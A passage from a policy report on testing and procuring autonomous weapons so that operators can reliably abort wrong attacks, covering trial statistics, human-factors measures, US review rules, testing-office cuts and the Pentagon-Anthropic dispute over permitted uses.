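| Measure | Seconds from the first visible sign of the error until the drone breaks off |
| Pass rule | No failures in 59 runs. A late stop, a missed error and a command the drone ignores all count as failures |

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software actually makes. An operator will notice more easily that the software has misidentified a red double-decker bus than a lorry under a long tarpaulin, so testers should draw on mistakes the software made in earlier tests.

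Errors in the test also have to be rare, because a crew that sees one every ten minutes will start looking for them. If one engagement in 50 is wrong, a test with 59 wrong engagements needs 2,950 engagements in total, which would take about 98 hours at two minutes each.

Testers can still use the routine engagements to count how many correct attacks the crews call off. Without that count, an operator who stopped every attack would get a perfect score. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on how many correct attacks crews may stop, such as 5 per cent.

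Testers need a way to plant the faults in the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a separate interface that lets them alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control software. It warns that such faults may not capture the full complexity of real conditions.

In their 2026 white paper, Sofia and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". They call for tests of override and abort controls with real operators, which they don't expect until 2029 or 2030. They also point out that the override command must travel over the kind of radio link the weapon will have in use, or the study will test an interface that fails once an enemy jams the link. Testers may be most tempted to simplify this part. The assessment comes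 from a German research institute that works mainly with civilian technology, so it can't rule out classified trials. But it suggests that buyers can't yet assume a supplier's abort button will work.

Testers can start from example requirements drafted by the NATO team whose six dimensions of control Boardman and McNeish describe. One is that a trained person must have "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with measurable criteria and matching acceptance tests. The drone trial is one way to do this for "sufficient time".

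### How many runs are enough

Suppose crews really stop exactly 95 per cent of errors. The chance that they stop every error in *n* runs is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 runs it is 36 per cent, so a perfect score could easily be luck. For 59 runs it falls just below 5 per cent, so testers who see 59 successes in a row can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. For any threshold *p*, they need the smallest *n* for which

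*p*<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Twenty successes in 20 runs show only that the success rate is at least about 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system with an 86 per cent success rate would still pass all 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05).

| Threshold | Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if crews really stop 99 per cent of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
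| 90 per cent | 0 | 29 | 75 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0 | 59 | 55 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1 | 93 | 76 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2 | 124 | 87 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0 | 299 | 5 per cent |

The last column matters to the manufacturer because a very good weapon would fail the test almost half the time if it had to complete 59 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure makes the test fairer but raises the number of runs to 93.

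Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. Suppose they planned 59 runs, saw one failure and then added 34 more runs to reach 93. A weapon right at the 95 per cent threshold would pass this improvised test about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

These figures also assume that every run is independent, which is unlikely if the same people do several. A careless crew tends to be careless each time. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

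effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per crew and *r* is the correlation between runs by the same crew. If 10 crews do six runs each and the correlation is 0.2, the 60 runs count as only 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent runs. Sixty successes would then support a claimed success rate of only about 90 per cent, so the weapon would not have met the requirement.

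More runs by the same 10 crews wouldn't solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.2 their effective total can never exceed 50. Twenty crews doing six runs each would be enough, as would 59 crews doing one each. The correction is approximate, and testers can't estimate the correlation from a test in which every crew succeeds every time, so they would need results from earlier trials or a cautious guess.

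An average can also hide a bad result. If crews stop every error when the link is clear but only 85 per cent when it is jammed, and a third of the runs have jamming, the average is 95 per cent. A standard that required 95 per cent in both conditions would need at least 59 independent runs in each.

### Measuring awareness, workload, trust and usability

The pass rule covers only whether crews stopped the attack. To find out why a crew failed, testers can measure what its operators knew and how hard they were working.

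The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Testers freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask operators questions, such as where the nearest civilian vehicle is, which object the drone is tracking and what it will do in the next 30 seconds. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The method is objective, but testers can't pause a live drone flight, and the questions partly test memory. In a variant called the Situation Present Assessment Method, the screens stay on and testers time the answers. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but less reliable, because people don't know what they have missed.

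Testers usually measure operators' workload with NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. These ratings can mislead when an operator misses something serious. For example, an operator who never noticed that the drone was attacking a bus may report a low workload. Testers can also collect heart-rate or eye-tracking data, or give operators a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops.

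Questionnaires can also measure trust, but behaviour is more informative because people may follow software they say they doubt, as the students in Skitka's study did. Testers should count how often operators accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. The System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire for usability, turns ten ratings into a score out of 100.

Puscas considers high usability and adequate training necessary for an interface to be an effective means of control, but neither is sufficient. An operator could understand the situation perfectly and find the screen pleasant to use, yet have no working link to the drone. Another could rate a tidy display highly even though it omits the one reading that would reveal an error.

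Scores are most useful when a weapon fails. If crews miss eight errors out of 59, the SAGAT answers might show that in six of those runs nobody had noticed the bus, which would suggest a problem with the display. If they had noticed it but run out of time, a better display might not help. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also says the methods assume fairly predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress. A standard could reasonably require these measurements, but a good questionnaire score should not make up for a missed stop.

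### What testers can check without operators

Much of a weapon's control equipment does not depend on human attention, and testers can check it more cheaply and thoroughly on a bench.

**Operating limits** are well suited to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a design has a given property. In one form, model checking, engineers write a simplified model of the weapon, and a program explores every situation the model can reach. Suppose the drone has four modes (searching, tracking, attacking and returning), the link is up or down, the drone is inside or outside its area, and its timer is running or has expired. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The program can check whether any sequence of events lets the drone begin an attack after the timer has expired. A real weapon has far more combinations, and according to the guidebook, the method takes a lot of resources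 for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

A proof also covers only what the engineers put in the model. They might prove that the drone never attacks when its navigation system places it outside the area, but it could still attack outside the area if an enemy feeds it a false position. Testers therefore need to spoof the navigation signal as well. Engineers also can't prove that a neural network will recognise a bus, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a bus looks like to a camera.

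Testing **lost-link behaviour** requires fault injection, in which testers cause a failure on purpose. They can cut the link during each mode, for half a second and for ten minutes. They can also block only the commands while video keeps arriving, a failure the operator may miss because the screen looks normal. Finally, they can restore the link mid-dive to see whether the drone accepts an abort.

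**Deactivation** tests measure how much of the time budget the machine uses. An automated rig can send the stop command thousands of times, including when the processor is overloaded or the recognition software has crashed. About 3,000 runs without a failure would support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability, and that many runs would be impractical with human crews.

**Logging** is the simplest to check. Testers run a known sequence of events and cut the power at the end. They then compare the weapon's record, including its copy of the operator's display, with their own.

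The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate rule-based monitor surrounds the autonomous software and can force the weapon into a safe state. This helps with machine learning because the monitor can enforce a boundary regardless of how the network reached its decision. But engineers still have to define the boundary, which the guidebook calls a significant challenge, and test the monitor.

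Bench tests can't replace trials with crews, because technical measures of a module's performance may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations (CNAS, 2025). For example, a stop command that works 99.9 per cent of the time in bench tests won't help if the crew sends it too late.

### What official guidance requires

The testing section of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing against "adaptive adversaries", including analysis of unanticipated behaviour and repeated cyber testing. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a test plan should cover them.

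But the section doesn't specify a number of trials or a success rate, and it doesn't mention operators or interfaces. Those appear in the list of checks before fielding, where officials must verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. That list applies only to weapons that need senior review. Operator-supervised air defences normally don't need it, even though their crews have some of the shortest times to intervene.

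A later Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), fills part of the gap. It covers AI-enabled systems in general, which would include decision-support software. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. This closely resembles the drone requirement but omits the 95 per cent figure.

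The manual also requires testers to keep a set of test examples that developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. Otherwise a developer could tune the software to the test, knowingly or not. The set must include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs.

The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It therefore wouldn't apply to a program that uses a language model to summarise intelligence on a target. The Pentagon planned to add both techniques once test procedures had matured.

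The autonomous systems guidebook covers earlier, developmental testing. For a system that needs approval for each action, it recommends testing mainly whether the interface lets people make informed decisions. For a supervised system, it recommends checking whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. It leaves out decision aids that don't act physically. A companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more broadly. Both guidebooks are advisory, so a programme could follow either one loosely.

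Britain's JSP 936 treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life. In a research paper that is not official policy, Boardman and McNeish go further on the human role. They want testers to formally assess whether human involvement is appropriate for every intended use, and to repeat the assessment when the military connects the system to others. An operator who can control each of two weapons separately might not be able to control both at once.

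### Assurance cases

No single test can establish that a weapon is controllable, so engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case. This is an argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. British defence contractors have long had to produce one form of it, the safety case.

The main claim about the drone is that crews can stop a wrong attack in time. This claim depends on four smaller ones, shown here with invented results.

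| Claim | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of the error reaches the screen | Review of recorded errors | 99 per cent |
| The crew sends the stop command in time | Trials with crews | 96 per cent |
| The command reaches the drone | Radio tests with jamming | 98 per cent |
| The drone breaks off | Automated bench tests | 99.9 per cent |

Each figure is above 95 per cent, but if the failures are independent, the whole chain works only 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.999 = 93 per cent of the time. A buyer who received the four reports separately might not notice this. The true figure could be lower if jamming coincides with the crew's busiest moments. This is a good reason to require at least one trial of the complete chain.

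The weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the weapon can be controlled. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers they should have caught, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A standard could require someone outside the project to write the opposing case and list the ways crews might fail to stop the weapon.

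### When the software changes

A successful trial applies only to the software version that crews used. Directive 3000.09 requires the military to check that changes made after initial operational testing haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states, meaning modes or conditions the weapon can be in, and may have to test each one. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system.

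A new recognition model, though, could affect control even if it adds no states. Suppose the old model often mistook buses for launchers, and crews learned to look out for buses. The new model makes half as many errors but mistakes fuel tankers for launchers, so crews may catch a smaller share of its errors. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, as the manual points out, and so can compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer.

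Weekly updates would make it impractical to repeat a 98-hour trial after each one. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which engineers trace what a change affects and re-examine only those parts of the assurance case. If the stop function is separate from the recognition software, testers needn't repeat the bench tests of the stop command for each new model. They could first run the new model on the independent data and compare its errors with the old model's. If it makes new kinds of errors, or makes errors in new places, crews would have to repeat the trial. This approach seems workable, but Sofia and colleagues expect a full demonstration for defence only between 2027 and 2029.

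Changes in the surroundings can also make a model less reliable, a problem known as drift. A model trained on summer images, for example, may do badly in snow. The manual calls for timely detection of drift, automatic alerts or disengagement, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. To check that the weapon remains controllable, armed forces would also have to monitor its operators, because a falling rate of cancelled attacks could mean either that the software has improved or that operators have stopped checking it.

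Airport security offers a way to tell the difference. Some X-ray machines occasionally insert a false image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. An army couldn't safely plant false targets during live operations, but it could plant them in regular exercises on the same consoles.

### An enemy who adapts

Most trials will use simulation because wrong engagements are dangerous and rare. Testers can combine simulated scenes with real operators and radios, then confirm a subset of the results on a range with dummy warheads. They can also try the software on a cheap substitute aircraft first. But a simulator contains only the terrain, weather and tactics that somebody programmed. An operator may also find a crisp simulated bus easier to recognise than a real one seen through dust and a shaking camera.

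The statistics are reliable only if future errors resemble those in the test, but in war an enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose crews stop 99 per cent of errors in 95 per cent of situations, but only 20 per cent in the rest, perhaps when smoke and jamming coincide. Their average is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95 per cent, so the weapon meets the requirement. An enemy who discovers those conditions can create them every time, and the crews will then stop only 20 per cent of errors.

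Testers can look for weak spots with search-based testing, in which a program repeatedly varies a scenario to find the worst result. Sofia and colleagues describe OpenSBT, an open-source tool that does this for automatic braking in cars. They think it could instead search for failures under jamming or false navigation signals, but the published validation doesn't cover those conditions. Armed forces can also use a red team, people who play the enemy and are free to change tactics as they learn.

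Neither method yields a probability, because in both the testers deliberately look for failures. A standard should exclude their results from the 59 runs and require testers to report both the success rate in representative conditions and the worst conditions anyone found. The commander could then keep the weapon out of those worst conditions, if they can be recognised in time.

### Certifying the weapon instead of the operator

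Mary Cummings, the engineer and former US Navy pilot behind the Tomahawk and drone experiments, thinks the emphasis on human control is misplaced. In a 2019 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, she argued for "meaningful human certification" instead, because people make poor decisions under time pressure and adding an operator may make a weapon look safer without saving anyone. On this view, officials should ask for proof that the weapon performs well enough, ideally better than people would in the same circumstances.

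In experiments on automation bias, people approve many wrong proposals, which supports her first premise. Certification is also based on a weapon's results, and it could be stricter than a rule about operators. For example, a manufacturer whose software often confused buses with launchers couldn't get a certificate by adding a stop button.

But proving that software is good enough without an operator takes a lot of testing. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of engagements and crews stop 95 per cent of those errors, one engagement in 1,000 ends in a wrong attack. Without the crew, the software would have to make one-twentieth as many errors to match that rate. Showing that it did would take about 3,000 engagements without an error, in fresh and realistic scenes, and a new model might require the whole test again. A claim that the software outperforms people would also need a reliable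 human error rate for comparison, which armed forces rarely publish.

The main objection is that performance tests can't cover situations nobody foresaw. A certificate is valid for the conditions tested, and other conditions keep arising in war. A person can sometimes recognise that something has gone wrong without having trained for it. Cummings's supporters could reply that people often fail to do so, and that trials with operators have the same limitation, since testers can plant only the errors they think of. Both points are fair and weaken the case for relying on the operator alone, but they don't show that the software would do better in an unforeseen situation.

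Certification is most persuasive for interceptors, because their crews have so little time to intervene. A drone that searches for an hour is harder to certify, because its tests may never have included a situation such as a driver waving a white shirt beside a launcher. The operator may be the only one who recognizes this as surrender.

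## How procurement rules and outside checks can enforce design requirements

A failed trial has no effect unless someone is able and willing to reject the weapon. Armed forces usually divide the power to reject it among the people who write the requirement, sign the contract, run the tests and approve the weapon for use.

### One requirement through a purchase

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for rocket launchers. Its staff decide that an operator must be able to call off any attack with one action, and that the drone must then break off within two seconds. Details vary between countries, but most purchases go through roughly these steps.

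| Step | Who can refuse | Evidence they see | How the requirement can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need statement | The senior officer who approves it | Reports from past operations, the time budget | The document asks for "operator oversight" and gives no time |
| Tender | The purchasing authority, which can reject a bid | Written bids, demonstrations | The abort becomes a feature that earns points, and a cheaper bid wins without it |
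| Contract clause | The contracting officer or the supplier, who can decline to sign | The draft wording, threshold and test | "Shall" becomes "should", or the two seconds cover only the console |
| Design review | The programme manager, who can withhold permission to build | Drawings, task analysis, a prototype | Engineers drop the backup radio to save weight and record a minor change |
| Acceptance test | The buyer's test team, which can refuse delivery | Stopping times measured with crews | The supplier's own experts operate the console over a perfect link |
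| Fielding decision | Senior officials | A summary of the tests, the legal review | Officials accept a failed test because the supplier promises a repair |
| Software update | Whoever approves the new version | The supplier's notes, and new tests if anyone ordered them | The update adds a confirmation box, and nobody times the abort again |

Losing a design requirement at the start of procurement does the most damage, because everyone later works from the same document. If the contract sets no time limit for breaking off an attack, the test team can't reject a drone for taking nine seconds to do it.

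A system can also miss the time requirement even when each supplier meets its own contract. If the console takes 0.5 seconds, the radio 1 second and the drone 1 second, the whole system takes 2.5 seconds. The buyer therefore needs to make one company responsible for the total time.

An army also finds it harder to refuse a drone as the purchase goes on. At the design review, fixing a slow abort only requires changing a drawing. By the acceptance test, the army may have spent most of the money and promised the drones to a brigade. A contract can counter this pressure by scheduling a crew trial with a prototype and holding back part of the payment until the finished drone passes.

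### Turning principles into clauses

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, offer a way to write such clauses. They argue that public bodies endorse principles such as human oversight but leave suppliers to decide how people will interact with the software. Their method turns each principle into a requirement for that interaction, and then into a clause of one of three types:

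- a mandatory requirement, which every bid must meet;
- an evaluation criterion, which earns a better design more points;
- an acceptance condition, which states how the buyer will check the feature before using it.

The two-second abort would be the drone's mandatory requirement. An evaluation criterion could favor a display that reveals errors earlier, and the acceptance condition would be passing a trial with ordinary crews and jamming.

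The taxonomy sorts requirements into five dimensions. Its examples are civilian, such as software for handling public casework, so a weapons buyer would have to add requirements to each dimension.

| Dimension | What a civilian buyer specifies | What a weapon buyer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | What the software must explain, to whom and when | The explanation must arrive before the last stopping point |
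| Human oversight and control | Where a person must confirm, and how to override or suspend the software | A maximum stopping time, behaviour when the link fails, and who has control during a handover |
| User competence and cognitive load | Training, clear warnings, limits on mental burden | A maximum number of weapons per operator, and trials with tired crews |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs of inputs, outputs, software versions and who did what | Logs that survive the loss of the drone, and investigators with clearance to read them |
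| Adaptivity and predictability | Limits on learning, notice of changes, approval of updates | No learning during use, and new crew trials when an update changes the errors crews must catch |

The evaluation criteria need the most care. Suppose a tender awards 60 points for price, 30 for performance and 10 for the interface. One bidder's drone has an excellent abort function and scores 10 for its interface. A rival's abort function barely works, so its interface scores 2, but its lower price earns 9 more points. If their performance scores are equal, the rival wins by a point. A weapons tender should exclude any bid whose abort function falls below a minimum standard, and award points for the function only if it exceeds that standard.

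A civilian agency can correct many mistakes afterwards. Abbasi and colleagues describe, for example, a clause that lets an official override any AI recommendation and requires a log of both the recommendation and the final decision. If the official wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the log helps that person appeal. A log can't reverse a strike, so a weapons contract has to put more weight on preventing errors.

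The taxonomy comes from a literature review that leaves testing to future work. It is a useful checklist for drafting contracts, but there is no evidence yet that contracts written this way produce better interfaces. It does identify a danger that matters for weapons: oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable" because of a poor interface or too little time.

### Senior review in the United States

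In the United States, Directive 3000.09 adds two reviews to the ordinary purchasing process for some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both reviews. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

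Prototypes made available for operational use also need the second review, because the Department of Defense counts this as fielding regardless of how the weapon was purchased. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
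- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a drone that can work autonomously might avoid senior review if the military fields it as semi-autonomous. A later change of settings could make it autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in this way without approval. It also calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. That document would be a good place to record which autonomous modes the software contains and who can unlock them.

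The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be broader than it seems. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon, which could fight a tank formation it happened to meet. The rule lets the cannon target only objects, but that includes tanks, which usually have people inside.

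In 2023 the Pentagon also extended the base-defense exemption to networked weapons outside the base. Breaking Defense points out that such a weapon could still fire after the network failed, with no supervisor on site. A strict reviewer might say the weapon would then no longer qualify, since its operators couldn't intervene.

At the review before development, officials check that the design has the capabilities needed for human judgment, but their list doesn't include the interface. The list for the review before fielding does, in the same words as the directive's interface clause, but by then a poor display is expensive to replace. Asking for a crew trial with a prototype at the first review would be a small change to the directive and would probably catch more problems.

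### Waivers and the public record

The deputy defense secretary can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements. But senior officials no longer check that it does.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces a law that requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's review. The notice must give the waiver's rationale and expected duration and describe the weapon. The law also covers any successor to the directive. But troops could use the weapon before the committees receive the notice, and if a new directive abolished the review, the secretary would no longer need a waiver or have to report one.

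The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists two earlier reporting laws. One requires the Pentagon to tell the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change. The other requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law on waivers added legal reviews to the annual report.

The public knows very little about how senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" since the policy began in 2012. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver.

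Later answers about the reviews were vaguer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to officials, who declined to discuss any particular weapon. One unnamed defence expert said in August 2023 that the process had started and that the updated directive's rigour was "being put into practice". There appears to be no later public count of reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether one has ever stopped a weapon or improved an interface.

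Senior review may also do more to help projects gain approval than to stop them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the rewritten procedure was meant to give project managers a "green light", because they would know which requirements they had to meet. This can still make systems easier to control, because a manager who knows that three officials will ask about the interface has a reason to pay for a good one.

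The review also covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would bring some targeting software under the interface clause, but officials would have to decide which software it covers, because a headquarters map also influences who gets attacked.

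### What legal reviewers look at

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of war, requires the states that joined it to carry out legal reviews of new weapons. The United States did not join, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons it buys or modifies. For weapons that need senior review, lawyers must complete a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

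The Department of Defense requires these legal reviews to address whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. It doesn't tell the lawyers to examine the interface, which senior officials check separately. A weapon exempt from senior review still gets a legal review, but the officials don't have to check its interface.

States rarely publish their legal reviews, so it is hard to establish whether lawyers examine operator interfaces in practice. There is a good argument that lawyers should. If a drone is lawful only because its operator can call off an attack when civilians appear, the lawyer's conclusion depends on whether the display shows the civilians in time. A lawyer who reads only a technical description might see that the drone has an abort function and approve it, even though crews stop only half of the attacks they should call off.

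Lawyers can't judge a display on their own, but they could ask the test team for the crews' success rate, the trial conditions and the errors the crews missed. They could then approve the drone with conditions, such as using it only where it can keep a communications link. If an update changed the crews' performance, the lawyers could use the conditions of approval to identify what to review again.

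### The test office and the case for speed

The Department of Defense's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is responsible for checking whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards. Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The office is independent of the programmes it examines and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The law requires its report on major programmes, not its approval, although CBS News says that no weapon can go into full production without the office's sign-off. A critical report can therefore damage a programme's reputation but can't stop the programme.

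In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, according to Military Times (2025). Reports differ on how many civilians the office had before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians.

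Members of the Senate and House armed services committees objected in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They quoted an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, showing that the number of programmes under the testing office's oversight had fallen from 265 to 173. The workload per civilian post still grew, from about 2.1 programmes with 126 posts to about 5.8 with 30. Some of the drop in programmes may be unrelated to staffing, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) refers to several factors behind it.

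The auditors concluded that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors they had been given more programmes, including some outside their expertise. Breaking Defense reports gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A tester who doesn't understand jamming may accept a trial of an operator's abort command over a link that would fail in war.

The cuts also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed the office's test data. Staff lost access to the data for about two months. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the U.S. Senate letter, so outsiders lost a source of evidence.

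GAO's findings concern testing in general, so they don't measure how often weapon programmes skip human factors work, or how often testers find a poor interface and fail to get it changed. The Navy largely left the destroyer McCain's controls to shipbuilders, which shows that human factors work can be skipped, but a single case doesn't establish how often this happens.

The case for speed is strong where troops already face a threat. A base without enough counter-drone weapons may lose people while it waits for officials to approve more, and even a perfect interface doesn't help them if the weapon arrives two years late. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ...". Slow testing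 can also become irrelevant if the supplier replaces the software before the report appears. The armed services run their own tests too, so a central office may repeat some of their work.

The dispute over the cuts is about who tests weapons. A service that has promised a weapon to its troops has an interest in passing it that an independent office lacks. Critics of the cuts may still favour fast testing. In a December 2025 audit, GAO recommended fast, repeated tests with testers involved early, and found that Pentagon policies for its main purchasing routes largely lacked these practices. Members of Congress also said the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation, although the memo forecast savings of more than $300 million a year.

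Independent testing of an abort function need not delay even an urgent purchase by much. The drone trial described earlier required about 98 hours of engagements, which four simulators running eight hours a day would finish in just over three days, though preparing the scenes and training the crews would take longer. If a base can't wait, officials could approve the weapon for a narrow use, such as shooting down small drones over the base, and let the approval expire after three months unless crews had passed the trial.

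### Faster routes and new organisations

Much of the buying now happens on routes with less outside scrutiny. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast American route for prototypes and weapons that the military can field quickly. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were under the test office's oversight. GAO recorded a concern that the services might be using it to avoid operational testing requirements. The directive's testing rules still apply to any autonomous weapons among them, but for about 95 of these efforts the independent office isn't checking. (The figures cover all kinds of weapons, not only autonomous ones.)

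The Pentagon has also reorganised how it buys uncrewed systems. Hegseth issued a memo creating the post of portfolio manager for offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

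The Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo. The command's mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and at low cost.

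A single command could make drones easier to control by setting the same abort requirement for every drone it buys, so that soldiers wouldn't have to learn a different procedure for each. But if it also ran the acceptance tests and approved the weapons, most of the people who could reject a weapon would work for an organisation whose stated mission is speed. Congress could avoid this by giving the command purchasing powers but leaving the final crew trial to someone outside it.

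Software updates are speeding up as well. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. AI can help programmers repair a confusing display within days instead of months. It also gives the military more versions to check, so a contract should require the supplier to run the automated stop test on every version and send the buyer the results.

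### When the supplier refuses

Suppliers can also refuse. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute that followed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might restrict some uses. The officials asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them.

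On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, this ruling undid the injunction.

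The dispute was about what the company would permit. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Elected governments, unlike private companies, answer for military decisions, so they can reasonably object when a supplier decides which lawful missions they may carry out. A company could also endanger troops by withdrawing software they rely on. But a supplier often knows its model's faults better than the buyer does. If it refuses to sell the model for a use the model can't handle reliably, the refusal gives the buyer useful information, as when an engine maker refuses to certify an engine for a heavier aircraft.

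The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, addresses this kind of dispute by telling agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether that approval could also let a company keep the power to disable a system. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the approval condition as covering both disabling and modifying a system, and summarises the demand as no "kill switches".

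The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the policies will become contract requirements. It describes the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

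A supplier's power to withdraw a model differs from an operator's power to stop a weapon. A supplier may withdraw a model for commercial, legal or ethical reasons, without seeing any particular battle, and the withdrawal may affect every unit that uses the model. An operator stops one attack, within seconds, because something on the screen looks wrong. A ban on supplier kill switches therefore neither removes the operator's abort button nor requires a weapon to have one.

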